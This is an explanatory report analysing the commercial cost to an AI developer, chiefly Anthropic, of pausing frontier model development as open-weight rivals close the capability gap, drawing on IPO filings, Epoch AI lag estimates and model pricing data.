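# What a pause would cost an AI developer as open-weight rivals catch up

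## Open-weight models, pauses and how AI developers earn money

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and charge people and businesses to use them. The industry calls the most capable models at a given time the frontier. Some researchers and executives want developers to pause, which means deliberately halting or delaying the training or release of more capable models while work on safety catches up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly lower the risk that something goes seriously wrong, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Amodei was asking the whole industry to slow down. A developer that did so alone would have a commercial problem,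 because its rivals, some of which let anyone download their models, would keep improving their products.

### Open-weight and closed models

A language model consists largely of numbers, often many billions, called parameters or weights. Training sets their values, which determine how the model responds. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and adapt it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and customers can use the model only through the owner's paid or controlled service. Claude is closed, while the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot are open-weight. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, points out that developers typically publish only the finished weights, without the training code or a clear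 description of the training data.

A cloud company that has never trained a model can download an open-weight one, load it onto its chips and charge for access, provided the licence allows it. Its competitors can sell the same model, so they compete on price, speed and reliability, and none of them has to earn back the cost of training. The price therefore tends towards the cost of inference, which is running a finished model to answer customers' requests. Demirer and colleagues (2025) and Nagle and Yue (2025), both cited by Björkegren, found that customers could use open-weight models at prices 70 to 90% below those of equally capable closed ones.

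Publishing weights is also close to irreversible, as Meta found out early. It announced its Llama model in February 2023 and gave the weights only to approved applicants, but someone leaked them a week later. Meta at first tried to take the copies down, and that July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China also released open-weight models, and Google and OpenAI, which mainly sell closed models, have since released a few.

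OpenAI, by contrast, had moved from open to closed. It published the code and weights of GPT-1, released GPT-2 in stages because of concerns about misuse, and kept GPT-3 and the main models after it closed. Björkegren writes that some observers noticed OpenAI became secretive at about the time its models became economically useful. Safety and profit were both reasons to keep the models closed, so outsiders could not easily tell which had motivated the decision. They face the same difficulty with decisions about pausing.

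Secrecy gives a closed developer pricing power, which is the ability to charge more than rivals, or more than cost, without losing most of its customers. That power lasts only while customers think the model is worth the higher price.

### How a developer earns money

The best public account of such a business is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that a US company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic filed it on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) gives the company's sales from the filing as $41 million in 2023 (its first year of commercial sales), $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first six months of 2026. An amended filing a week later added a third quarter of roughly $17 billion, bringing the nine-month total to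 $33.24 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

Most of this money comes from metered use. Developers charge for each token, roughly a short word or part of one, that a customer sends or the model returns. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that business customers paying by consumption brought Anthropic about $13.1 billion in the first half of 2026, or roughly 80% of its revenue. Most of the rest came from subscriptions, such as the "Pro" and "Max" plans listed in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. If a better or cheaper rival appears, a metered customer can send fewer requests without having to cancel, as a subscriber would, and Anthropic may not find out until the customer's bill falls.

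Anthropic also sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose customers can buy access through their existing cloud accounts. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. The 48% and the 80% should not be added together, because most metered use and much of the cloud resale are the same sales counted in two ways. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic books the full amount the cloud customer pays as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost.

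Anthropic's fees to resellers and other channel partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year, against cloud sales of about $7.8 billion in the half. If nearly all the fees went to the three cloud companies, they kept about a third of what their customers paid for Claude. A dollar of lost cloud revenue would then cost Anthropic about 65 cents, before any savings on running the model.

More than 11,900 large business customers, each spending at least $100,000 a year, supplied 74% of Anthropic's first-half revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO*. Five unnamed customers accounted for about a quarter of sales in the nine months to September (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Many of the contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been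 offering discounts to customers who sign multi-year deals with a fixed minimum. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, less than it sold in the second quarter.

Press reports often quote a different figure, the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. According to Reuters Breakingviews, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic multiplies its last 28 days of consumption sales by 13, then adds twelve times its monthly subscription income. By this measure Anthropic had passed $47 billion in the spring of 2026, though it earned $16.29 billion in the whole first half. Using the run rate as a forecast means assuming that last month's metered customers will still be there in eleven months, which a pause might put in doubt.

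Anthropic told investors that "substantially all of our revenue" came from its AI tools, according to an Agence France-Presse report carried by TechCentral.ie. Google and Meta also earn money from advertising, and Microsoft and SpaceX from cloud businesses. A cloud owner may even recover lost revenue, because a customer who drops Claude for an open-weight model hosted on Amazon's servers still pays Amazon. Google and Amazon hold stakes in Anthropic, so its decline would matter to them, but they could survive losses that Anthropic could not. The commercial argument against pausing is therefore strongest for companies that sell little besides their own closed models.

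### Four kinds of pause

People use "pause" for several different acts, which interrupt a model's development at different points. A developer begins with pretraining, the largest training stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data. The developer then trains the model further, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. A good deal of the model's skill at coding and other long tasks comes from this further training. After testing, the developer releases the model. Meanwhile, researchers look for methods that will make the next model better or cheaper.

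| Kind of pause | What stops | What can continue | When customers would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed pretraining | The start of the next large model | Further training and release of models already pretrained | Months later, when the next generation is late |
| Halted reinforcement learning | The later training that sharpens a pretrained model | Pretraining and research | Sooner, when the next upgrade is late |
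| Withheld release | The sale of a finished model | All training and research, and use inside the company | From the expected release date |
| Full stop to capability research | All training of more capable models and the search for better methods | Safety work and the running of existing models | Gradually, with the longest recovery |

Existing products stay on sale in all four cases. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on computing to serve customers and at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. After the cost of serving customers, it kept about 85 cents of each dollar of sales. A company in that position can stop training and keep earning money from its existing products.

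A developer that paused might even earn a little more for a while. Anthropic describes its computing capacity as one pool shared by all its work, and says that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply. If a developer halted training, the chips it had been using could, at least in part, serve paying customers. Withholding a release would free very little capacity, since the company has already done and paid for the training.

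A developer that stopped all research, including work on efficiency, would have to use its own profit to match a rival's price cut. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through a lower price and better efficiency together, and that it protected its margins. Whether a pause covers efficiency research depends on how the pause is defined, and that definition is important for the company's finances.

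Partial pauses have already happened. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

### The suspected chain of loss

The fear is that if a developer pauses, rivals will catch up, prices will fall, customers will leave, the developer's revenue and then its valuation will drop, and it will resume development. Each step depends on the one before it, and each could be weaker than it sounds.

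While a developer pauses, its rivals can keep improving and catch up. AFP cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models take about four months on average to match the best closed model, a delay known as the open-weight lag. A six-week pause is shorter than that lag, while a one-year pause is about three times as long. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its own precautions may leave its models improving more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. AFP also reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Customers usually move to the newest version when there is one, so this figure doesn't show how many would have left without a new model.

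Prices fall through commoditization, when products become so alike that buyers choose on price. Anthropic warned investors that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", and its sales already show some pressure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters. She suggests that competitors' price cuts may be the reason. Anthropic may also have been passing some efficiency gains on to customers. It was releasing new models throughout the period, so part of this loss would occur even without a pause, and only the additional loss should count as a cost of pausing.

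Customers leave if the saving exceeds their switching cost, which is the money, work and risk of moving to another model. If a rival is equally good and cheaper, a developer can cut its price and keep the customer, or hold its price and lose the customer. It is easy to count the same dollar twice by adding both losses for one customer. The money at risk is the developer's contestable revenue, the part of its sales that would move, or would need a price cut to keep, once such a rival exists.

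Lost revenue may also show up as slower growth. Anthropic's sales grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. A company growing that fast could lose a lot of business to rivals and still report higher sales than in the previous quarter.

Investors would still mind, because they pay for expected growth. AFP reports that shareholders were floating a $2 trillion valuation for Anthropic in mid-August, and that expectations fell to around $1.5 trillion after word of the slower third quarter. The company then priced its IPO at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, which brought the valuation back to about $2 trillion. The valuation had fallen by half a trillion dollars and recovered within roughly three months, without a comparable change in the business. Valuations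 are sensitive to news about growth, but they are a noisy measure of what a pause would do.

Executives and directors decide whether to restart a training run, and they may have reasons to hold out even if the share price falls. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. But it would also be under pressure to resume because of its compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for chips or cloud capacity over many years, often whether or not it uses them.

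This raises two questions. The first is how much revenue and value a developer would lose, how quickly, and whether it could afford the loss. The loss could be small even if each step in the argument for it is plausible.

Developers and governments who resist pausing often cite national security, fearing that a rival state, usually China, would take the lead in a technology with military uses. Lost business may be the stronger reason, or the two may be hard to separate. Björkegren observes that Chinese laboratories tend to publish their weights while many American ones keep theirs closed, so the company that undercuts an American developer on price is often also the one that worries officials in Washington. In some cases, though, the two motives would lead to different responses. A French open-weight model from Mistral threatens Anthropic's prices as surely as a Chinese one does, but hardly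 anyone in Washington would call it a security threat.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if other developers don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That policy could come from fear of losing customers, or from a sincere belief that if one careful developer pauses, less careful ones will lead AI development.

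## How long a model keeps its commercial lead

A developer that stops releasing better models keeps its lead until rivals release models that customers find as good. How soon that happens depends partly on the age of the developer's best model. If open-weight developers need four months to match the best closed model, a developer that released that model two months ago and pauses today has about two months of lead left. If it had planned no release in those two months, customers would have no reason yet to notice the pause.

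### The open-weight lag

The best-known estimates of the lag between closed and open-weight models come from Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to match each score that a closed model had set since the start of 2023. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up once the difference between their scores was no longer statistically significant. The average delay was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch's headline figure was three months.

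The time rivals take to catch up varies widely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match OpenAI's GPT-4. In 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B scored as high as the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

In May 2026, Epoch AI used a different method to estimate again how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test favors open-weight models because it counts a match if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of many recalculations on resampled benchmark results. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher central score, the lag was six months. Since the method changed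 and the earlier estimate had a wide margin of error, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open-weight developers are falling further behind.

Dario Amodei has given a longer figure, six to twelve months, for Chinese models, but he was comparing countries, while Epoch AI was comparing open-weight models with closed ones. When Epoch compared countries, it found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, which is within Amodei's range. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. Although the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's May data were Chinese, the open-weight and Chinese lags differ, probably in part because Llama, an American model, shortened only the open-weight lag in 2024.

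The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although private tests may overstate it if the companies hosting the open-weight models run them badly. Doubling Epoch's four months gives eight, again inside Amodei's range. Epoch can also only score models with enough public results, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best ones, whereas Amodei knows what Anthropic has not released.

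Newer estimates mostly put the lag at more than four months, at least for particular skills. Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*, reports that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity in October 2026 (GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai) matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. The lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. But *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different general index and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after only 3.4 months. On the same index in June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

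Customers care more about their own tasks than about an index. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (August 2026) judged that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks (long jobs a model carries out largely by itself) that had driven Anthropic's growth. The lag may already be close to zero for customers with ordinary coding work, but half a year for those looking for flaws in secure software.

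### Closed rivals catch up first

A paused leader would probably first face serious competition from other closed developers, who overtake one another within weeks. The table lists each model that held the top score after mid-November 2025, up to the one that GPT-5.5 Pro replaced in April. The scores and release dates come from Epoch AI's May 2026 data.

| Highest-scoring model | Developer | Released | Score | Time until a higher score |
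|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 8 weeks |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 2 weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 7 weeks |

Most of these models led by about a point, which is less than the uncertainty in the scores, so many customers may not have noticed when the lead changed.

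If OpenAI had stopped releasing models after GPT-5.2 Pro and its rivals had carried on as they did, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed that model after eight weeks, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro after ten and Meta's Muse Spark after 17. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, still scored 2.6 points below GPT-5.2 Pro in late May, 24 weeks after the pause would have begun, though that might have counted as a match under Epoch's generous test. If OpenAI had instead stopped in March, after GPT-5.4 Pro, its lead would have lasted longer, because Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May both scored lower.

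PitchBook, which researches companies for investors, estimated in *Anthropic* (2026) that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months, which looks long beside these dates. It argued that the lead mattered less than switching costs, because large companies had built Claude deep into the systems they use to write and check software.

Closed developers may not always be so far ahead of open-weight ones. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Claude models held the top three places on a coding benchmark that day, but the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro came fourth, only 1.5 points behind Fable 5.2, according to Lasn (2026), a software developer who writes about Anthropic. If the gap on coding stays that small, a leader that paused could face closed and open-weight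 rivals almost at once.

All of these estimates assume that progress continues at roughly its recent pace. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core plan is for AI systems to do more and more of the work of improving their successors, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if this fails. If Anthropic is right, a developer that stopped for six months while its rivals reached that point could end up much more than six months behind. The lags that Epoch measured in 2023 to 2026 would then be a poor guide to how far a pause would set a developer back.

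### Sales of new models and old ones

Models less than six months old earned more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. That share alone is not enough to conclude that a Claude model loses most of its buyers after six months, or that a pause would be very dangerous.

Anthropic's growth alone could produce such a figure. The company's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. That was 132% more than in the previous quarter, which implies revenue of about $2 billion in the last quarter of 2025. By the second quarter of 2026, revenue was $11.56 billion. If the customers of late 2025 had kept spending $2 billion a quarter on the same models, and only the additional spending had gone to new ones, new models would still have earned about 82% of second-quarter revenue. The same calculation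 for the third quarter, with the first quarter as the baseline, gives 72%.

Many customers moved from an old Claude model to a new one, often because it was better or cheaper. During a pause, their alternative to an old Claude would be a rival's model, which would mean testing new software and perhaps approving a new supplier, so some who upgraded readily within Anthropic's range would stay with their old model.

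A better argument for the importance of new models is that much of the growth might not have happened without them. Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude had raised sales, TechCentral.ie reports. Its example was a model it launched at a lower price in November 2025, after which quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132%, according to The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026). But demand for Claude Code, its programming tool, grew rapidly in the same months, so the new model can't account for all of the increase.

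Outsiders can't tell from Anthropic's sales so far how long a model keeps its commercial lead, because the company has replaced its best models quickly. In Epoch's data, which runs from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the longest gap between Opus releases was less than four months.

### Anthropic's third quarter of 2026

Anthropic appears to have fallen behind in the summer of 2026 without pausing, so its third quarter is the closest thing to a test of how losing the lead affects revenue. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) reports that quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%; earlier reports gave preliminary figures of 145% and 45%. Monthly revenue growth fell from 88% in February to 4% in September, according to a calculation by former Wall Street analyst Henry Blodget reported in The Irish Times.

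Anthropic's percentage growth slowed partly because its sales were already larger, and a company with $11.56 billion in quarterly sales has to add far more dollars than a smaller one to grow at the same rate. But Anthropic also added fewer dollars, with revenue rising by $5.4 billion in the third quarter compared with $6.8 billion in the second.

thezvi mainly blames the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Many users disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, concerns about how Anthropic retains customers' data put some off Fable, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Use of OpenAI's programming tool, Codex, had risen tenfold since early August, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). Astra itself arrived only in September, so it can't explain a slowdown in July or August, though it may help to explain why September was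 the weakest month.

Anthropic said part of the explanation was that people use its tools less in the summer. The Irish Times is sceptical because seasonal patterns usually appear in mature businesses. But most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much people use Claude at work, and a fast-growing company could lose some of that use in August even if no one had seen the pattern before.

Customers may also have been spending less for reasons unrelated to quality. The Hindustan Times article describes companies limiting their engineers' AI spending, and large buyers such as Meta and Microsoft steering staff towards their own tools. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products was close to saturation.

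October's figures make saturation a less likely explanation for the slowdown. Anthropic's run rate rose 14% in one month, from about $71 billion at the end of September to $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. The increase came soon after the release of Opus 5.5, which thezvi considered clearly the best model available and had expected to revive growth. It also came as people returned from summer holidays, which fits the seasonal explanation. Weaker models seem the most likely main cause of the slowdown, given Codex's gains and the timing of the recovery, but the evidence can't cleanly separate their effect from the season's.

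Anthropic's high net revenue retention doesn't rule out that customers cut their spending in August. This measure, which tracks how much existing customers spend over time, was about 900%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Companies usually calculate it against a year earlier, so it mostly reflects the boom in the first half of 2026.

The third quarter is mildly reassuring for a developer considering a pause. Anthropic had a weak few months against strong competition, including new open-weight models, and its sales still grew by almost half. Growth picked up again when it released a better model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei claims that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. But the third quarter probably understates the cost of a pause lasting more than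 a few months, because Anthropic was releasing new models all summer, and a developer that released nothing would fall further behind each month.

### Rivals that learn from the leader

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. According to Lasn, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and had trained their own models on the results. If trailing developers rely on distillation, a leader that releases nothing new might slow them down as well as itself.

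mtslive, in *America First*, makes a version of this argument for the whole industry: if American developers coordinated to slow down, open-weight models from other countries would probably slow too. The argument draws on a rough estimate by Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, of what lies behind the progress of Chinese developers, and mtslive does not know how confident Leech is in it. Lasn admits that he can't tell how much of any rival model came from Claude.

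A pause by one developer alone would do much less to slow its followers. Its existing models would stay on sale, so followers could keep learning from them until they caught up. After that, they could learn from the newer models of other closed developers. A pause by all the leading closed developers together would have a stronger effect, because followers would then have no better model to copy.

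A developer that pauses only its public releases can keep a finished model away from distillers while its own researchers continue to use it. mtslive notes that slower public releases needn't mean much slower progress inside a company. The developer could then return to the market with a larger improvement than its rivals expected, though this would help only if its customers had waited.

Distillers are also customers, since they pay for the answers they copy. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) lists their contribution to Anthropic's revenue as a question the amended filing left open. If they stopped buying because Anthropic had nothing new to copy, Anthropic would lose some sales even if it kept all its ordinary customers.

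## How open-weight rivals limit what a developer can charge

Competition between hosts keeps the price of an open-weight model close to the cost of running it. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) relies on this in its study of AI prices. A customer will pay more than the open-weight price for a closed model only if it does better work or switching away from it is too much trouble.

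### The price cap

A customer who stays with a closed model pays its price. A customer who leaves pays the open-weight price, loses whatever the closed model did better, and bears the cost of moving. Staying is cheaper as long as the closed model's price is below the sum of those three amounts. The most a developer can charge a given customer for a task is therefore:

Highest price = open-weight price + value of the closed model's extra quality + switching cost

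Suppose a software company sends 100,000 coding tasks a year to a closed model. An open-weight model would cost $1.00 a task, but it fails on 10% of tasks, while the closed model fails on 6%. Each failure costs the company $20 of an engineer's time, so the closed model's lower failure rate is worth 4% of $20, or 80 cents a task. Testing the open-weight model and adapting the company's software to it would cost $20,000, or 20 cents a task over a year. The closed developer can therefore charge up to $2.00 a task.

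These figures are made up, but the prices are realistic. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, put the cost of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 at about $0.94 a task in July 2026, roughly half that of Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*.

If the developer pauses, its model stays the same while open-weight models improve. The table assumes that running the closed model costs 30 cents a task, which is 15% of the starting price and close to Anthropic's average in the first half of 2026.

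| Stage of the pause | Open-weight price | Extra quality | Switching cost | Highest price | Left after running the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | $0.80 | $0.20 | $2.00 | $1.70 |
| Open-weight model fails on 8% of tasks | $1.00 | $0.40 | $0.20 | $1.60 | $1.30 |
| Open-weight model fails on 6%, the same as the closed one | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.90 |
| Its price also falls by a third | $0.67 | $0.00 | $0.20 | $0.87 | $0.57 |
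| Open-weight model fails on only 4% | $0.67 | −$0.40 | $0.20 | $0.47 | $0.17 |

By the time the open-weight model has caught up and become a third cheaper, the highest price the closed developer can charge has fallen by 57% and its profit per task by two-thirds.

The cap varies by customer. A bank that loses $200 on every failure would value the same four-point gap at $8 a task and pay up to $9.20. If the developer charges everyone $2.00, the bank has no reason to leave until the gap shrinks below half a point. A pause would therefore weaken the developer's pricing power over low-stakes work long before it affected work where mistakes are expensive.

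Open-weight prices can also rise. Moonshot charged $0.95 per million input tokens (those the customer sends) and $4 per million output tokens (those the model returns) for a model it released in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Open model Kimi K2.7 Code undercuts GPT-5.5 and Claude*. A month later, Moonshot charged $3 and $15 for K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Few companies are likely to have the hardware to host a model that large, so Moonshot probably faces less competition in selling access to it.

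Moonshot launched its next model, K3.1 Pro, in October at $2 and $10 but promised the weights only by 4 November, according to Exame's *Kimi K3.1 Pro chega com foco em programação e API mais barata* (2026). It therefore chose that price before any other host could undercut it. But publishing weights makes it hard to raise the price of an older model, because other hosts can keep selling K2.7 Code whatever Moonshot charges for K3. Gundlach and colleagues did see a few old models become more expensive, generally when the cheapest hosts stopped offering them.

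### Why the cap works even if nobody leaves

In bargaining theory, neither side accepts a deal worse than what it could get by walking away. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by computer scientists and economists, applies this to AI and argues that once a good open-weight model exists, it limits what closed developers can charge "even in the absence of user migration".

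In the example above, a customer with an open-weight alternative that had caught up could ask for $1.20 a task when its contract came up for renewal. If the developer agreed, it would keep the customer but earn 40% less from the same work, and the open-weight model would gain no sales. The technology analyst Patience (2026) writes in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". Figures on how many customers switch would not show this loss.

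The argument is mostly theoretical, though He and colleagues cite industry reports that DeepSeek's prices have anchored what Chinese developers charge since early 2025, even for customers who never moved to DeepSeek. Customers also need to make a believable threat to switch, which is difficult if they have never tested an open-weight model on their own work. Small customers who pay list prices don't negotiate, so they benefit only if the developer cuts prices for everyone.

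A developer can make a customer's threat to switch less believable by raising the switching cost. Developers do this, according to He and colleagues, with their own formats for connecting models to software tools, services that remember a customer's past work, and stored indexes of the customer's documents. A developer that had stopped training could still build such products, so switching cost is the part of the formula it could most easily raise during a pause. But others are working to lower it. Shared technical standards make it easier to connect the same tools to different models, and Patience reports that Google has launched an agent for office work that chooses between Gemini and Claude for each job.

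### Price cuts since 2024

Morningstar, an investment research company, estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a fixed level of performance fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026, from $17 to 50 cents, or roughly sevenfold each year, TechCentral.ie reports. This figure is more useful to a developer considering a pause than the average price of AI, because a paused developer's best model stays at one level of performance while that level gets cheaper.

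The prices of individual models have moved less smoothly. Anthropic cut the price of its top Opus model by two-thirds in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*. Its next Opus price cut, of 20%, came in September 2026. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the prices of two GPT-5.6 models on 30 July 2026, three weeks after releasing them, and that such cuts often come months after a launch. The table gives list prices per million tokens.

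| Date | Model | Type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Closed | $15.00 | $75.00 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| June 2026 | Kimi K2.7 Code | Open-weight | $0.95 | $4.00 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $3.00 | $15.00 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Closed | $5.00 | $25.00 |
| July 2026, after the cut | GPT-5.6 Terra | Closed | $2.00 | $12.00 |
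| July 2026, after the cut | GPT-5.6 Luna | Closed | $0.20 | $1.20 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4.00 | $20.00 |
| October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open-weight | $2.00 | $10.00 |

In June, Anthropic's Opus model cost about six times as much per output token as Moonshot's newest model. By October it cost only twice as much, mainly because Moonshot had raised its prices. The price of Opus 5.5 is calculated from the 20% cut and is consistent with TechCentral.ie's report that K3.1 Pro costs half as much.

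In October, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model. According to Patience, the model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers, though a large company would probably still need a host or its own data centre. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from the model. The release matters most to customers who refuse to use Chinese models, because they can now threaten to switch to an American open-weight model.

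### What drove the cuts

Luna, which TechCentral.ie calls one of OpenAI's flagships, is the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% and that of the mid-range Terra by 20%, and left the price of Sol, the most powerful, unchanged. This pattern fits the idea that open-weight rivals limit what a developer can charge, since customers are most likely to find an open-weight model good enough for the simple, high-volume work that Luna does.

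OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the price cuts to efficiency. OpenAI used Sol to improve the software that runs its models, which lowered the cost of serving customers by 20% and raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. Even if the two gains are separate and apply fully to Luna, they lower its costs by only about 30%, which is enough to explain Terra's price cut but not Luna's. OpenAI also credits years of earlier improvements, but it would have known about those when it set Luna's original price three weeks earlier. If the new price still covers Luna's costs, the old one was at least three and a half times those costs, and OpenAI gave up most of that margin.

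It is less clear which competitors OpenAI was responding to. Axios mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and The Decoder's headline, *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut*, makes the same connection. But Willison (2026), a software developer, compared Luna with other closed models and moved one of his own sites from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Luna that day. Luna's new price is exactly 20% below Flash-Lite's for both input and output. This could be a coincidence, but it suggests that OpenAI was watching Google at least as closely as Moonshot.

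Closed rivals also seem to have put more pressure on Anthropic that month than open-weight ones did. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and Kimi K3 scored 57, at about the same cost per task. Opus 4.8 scored 56 and cost twice as much. A customer unhappy with Opus could therefore switch to OpenAI and get a slightly better model than Kimi K3 for about the same price, without having to work with an unfamiliar Chinese supplier.

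Anthropic responded with Opus 5, a better model than Opus 4.8 at the same price per token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* claims that, on one coding benchmark, the model came within 0.5% of the best score of Fable 5, a more expensive Claude model, at half the cost per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance* describes the release as a response to price pressure from Sol and Chinese developers.

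Lower costs probably explain more of the September cut in Opus's price than competition does. If Anthropic protected its margins, as it says, its costs must have fallen by a similar proportion. But it might have kept the savings as profit if it had faced no competition.

A developer's price cuts can also limit what open-weight rivals charge. After OpenAI's July cut, Terra cost less than Moonshot's Kimi K3. In October, Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro at $2 for input, the same as Terra, and slightly below Terra for output. Moonshot may have been responding to OpenAI.

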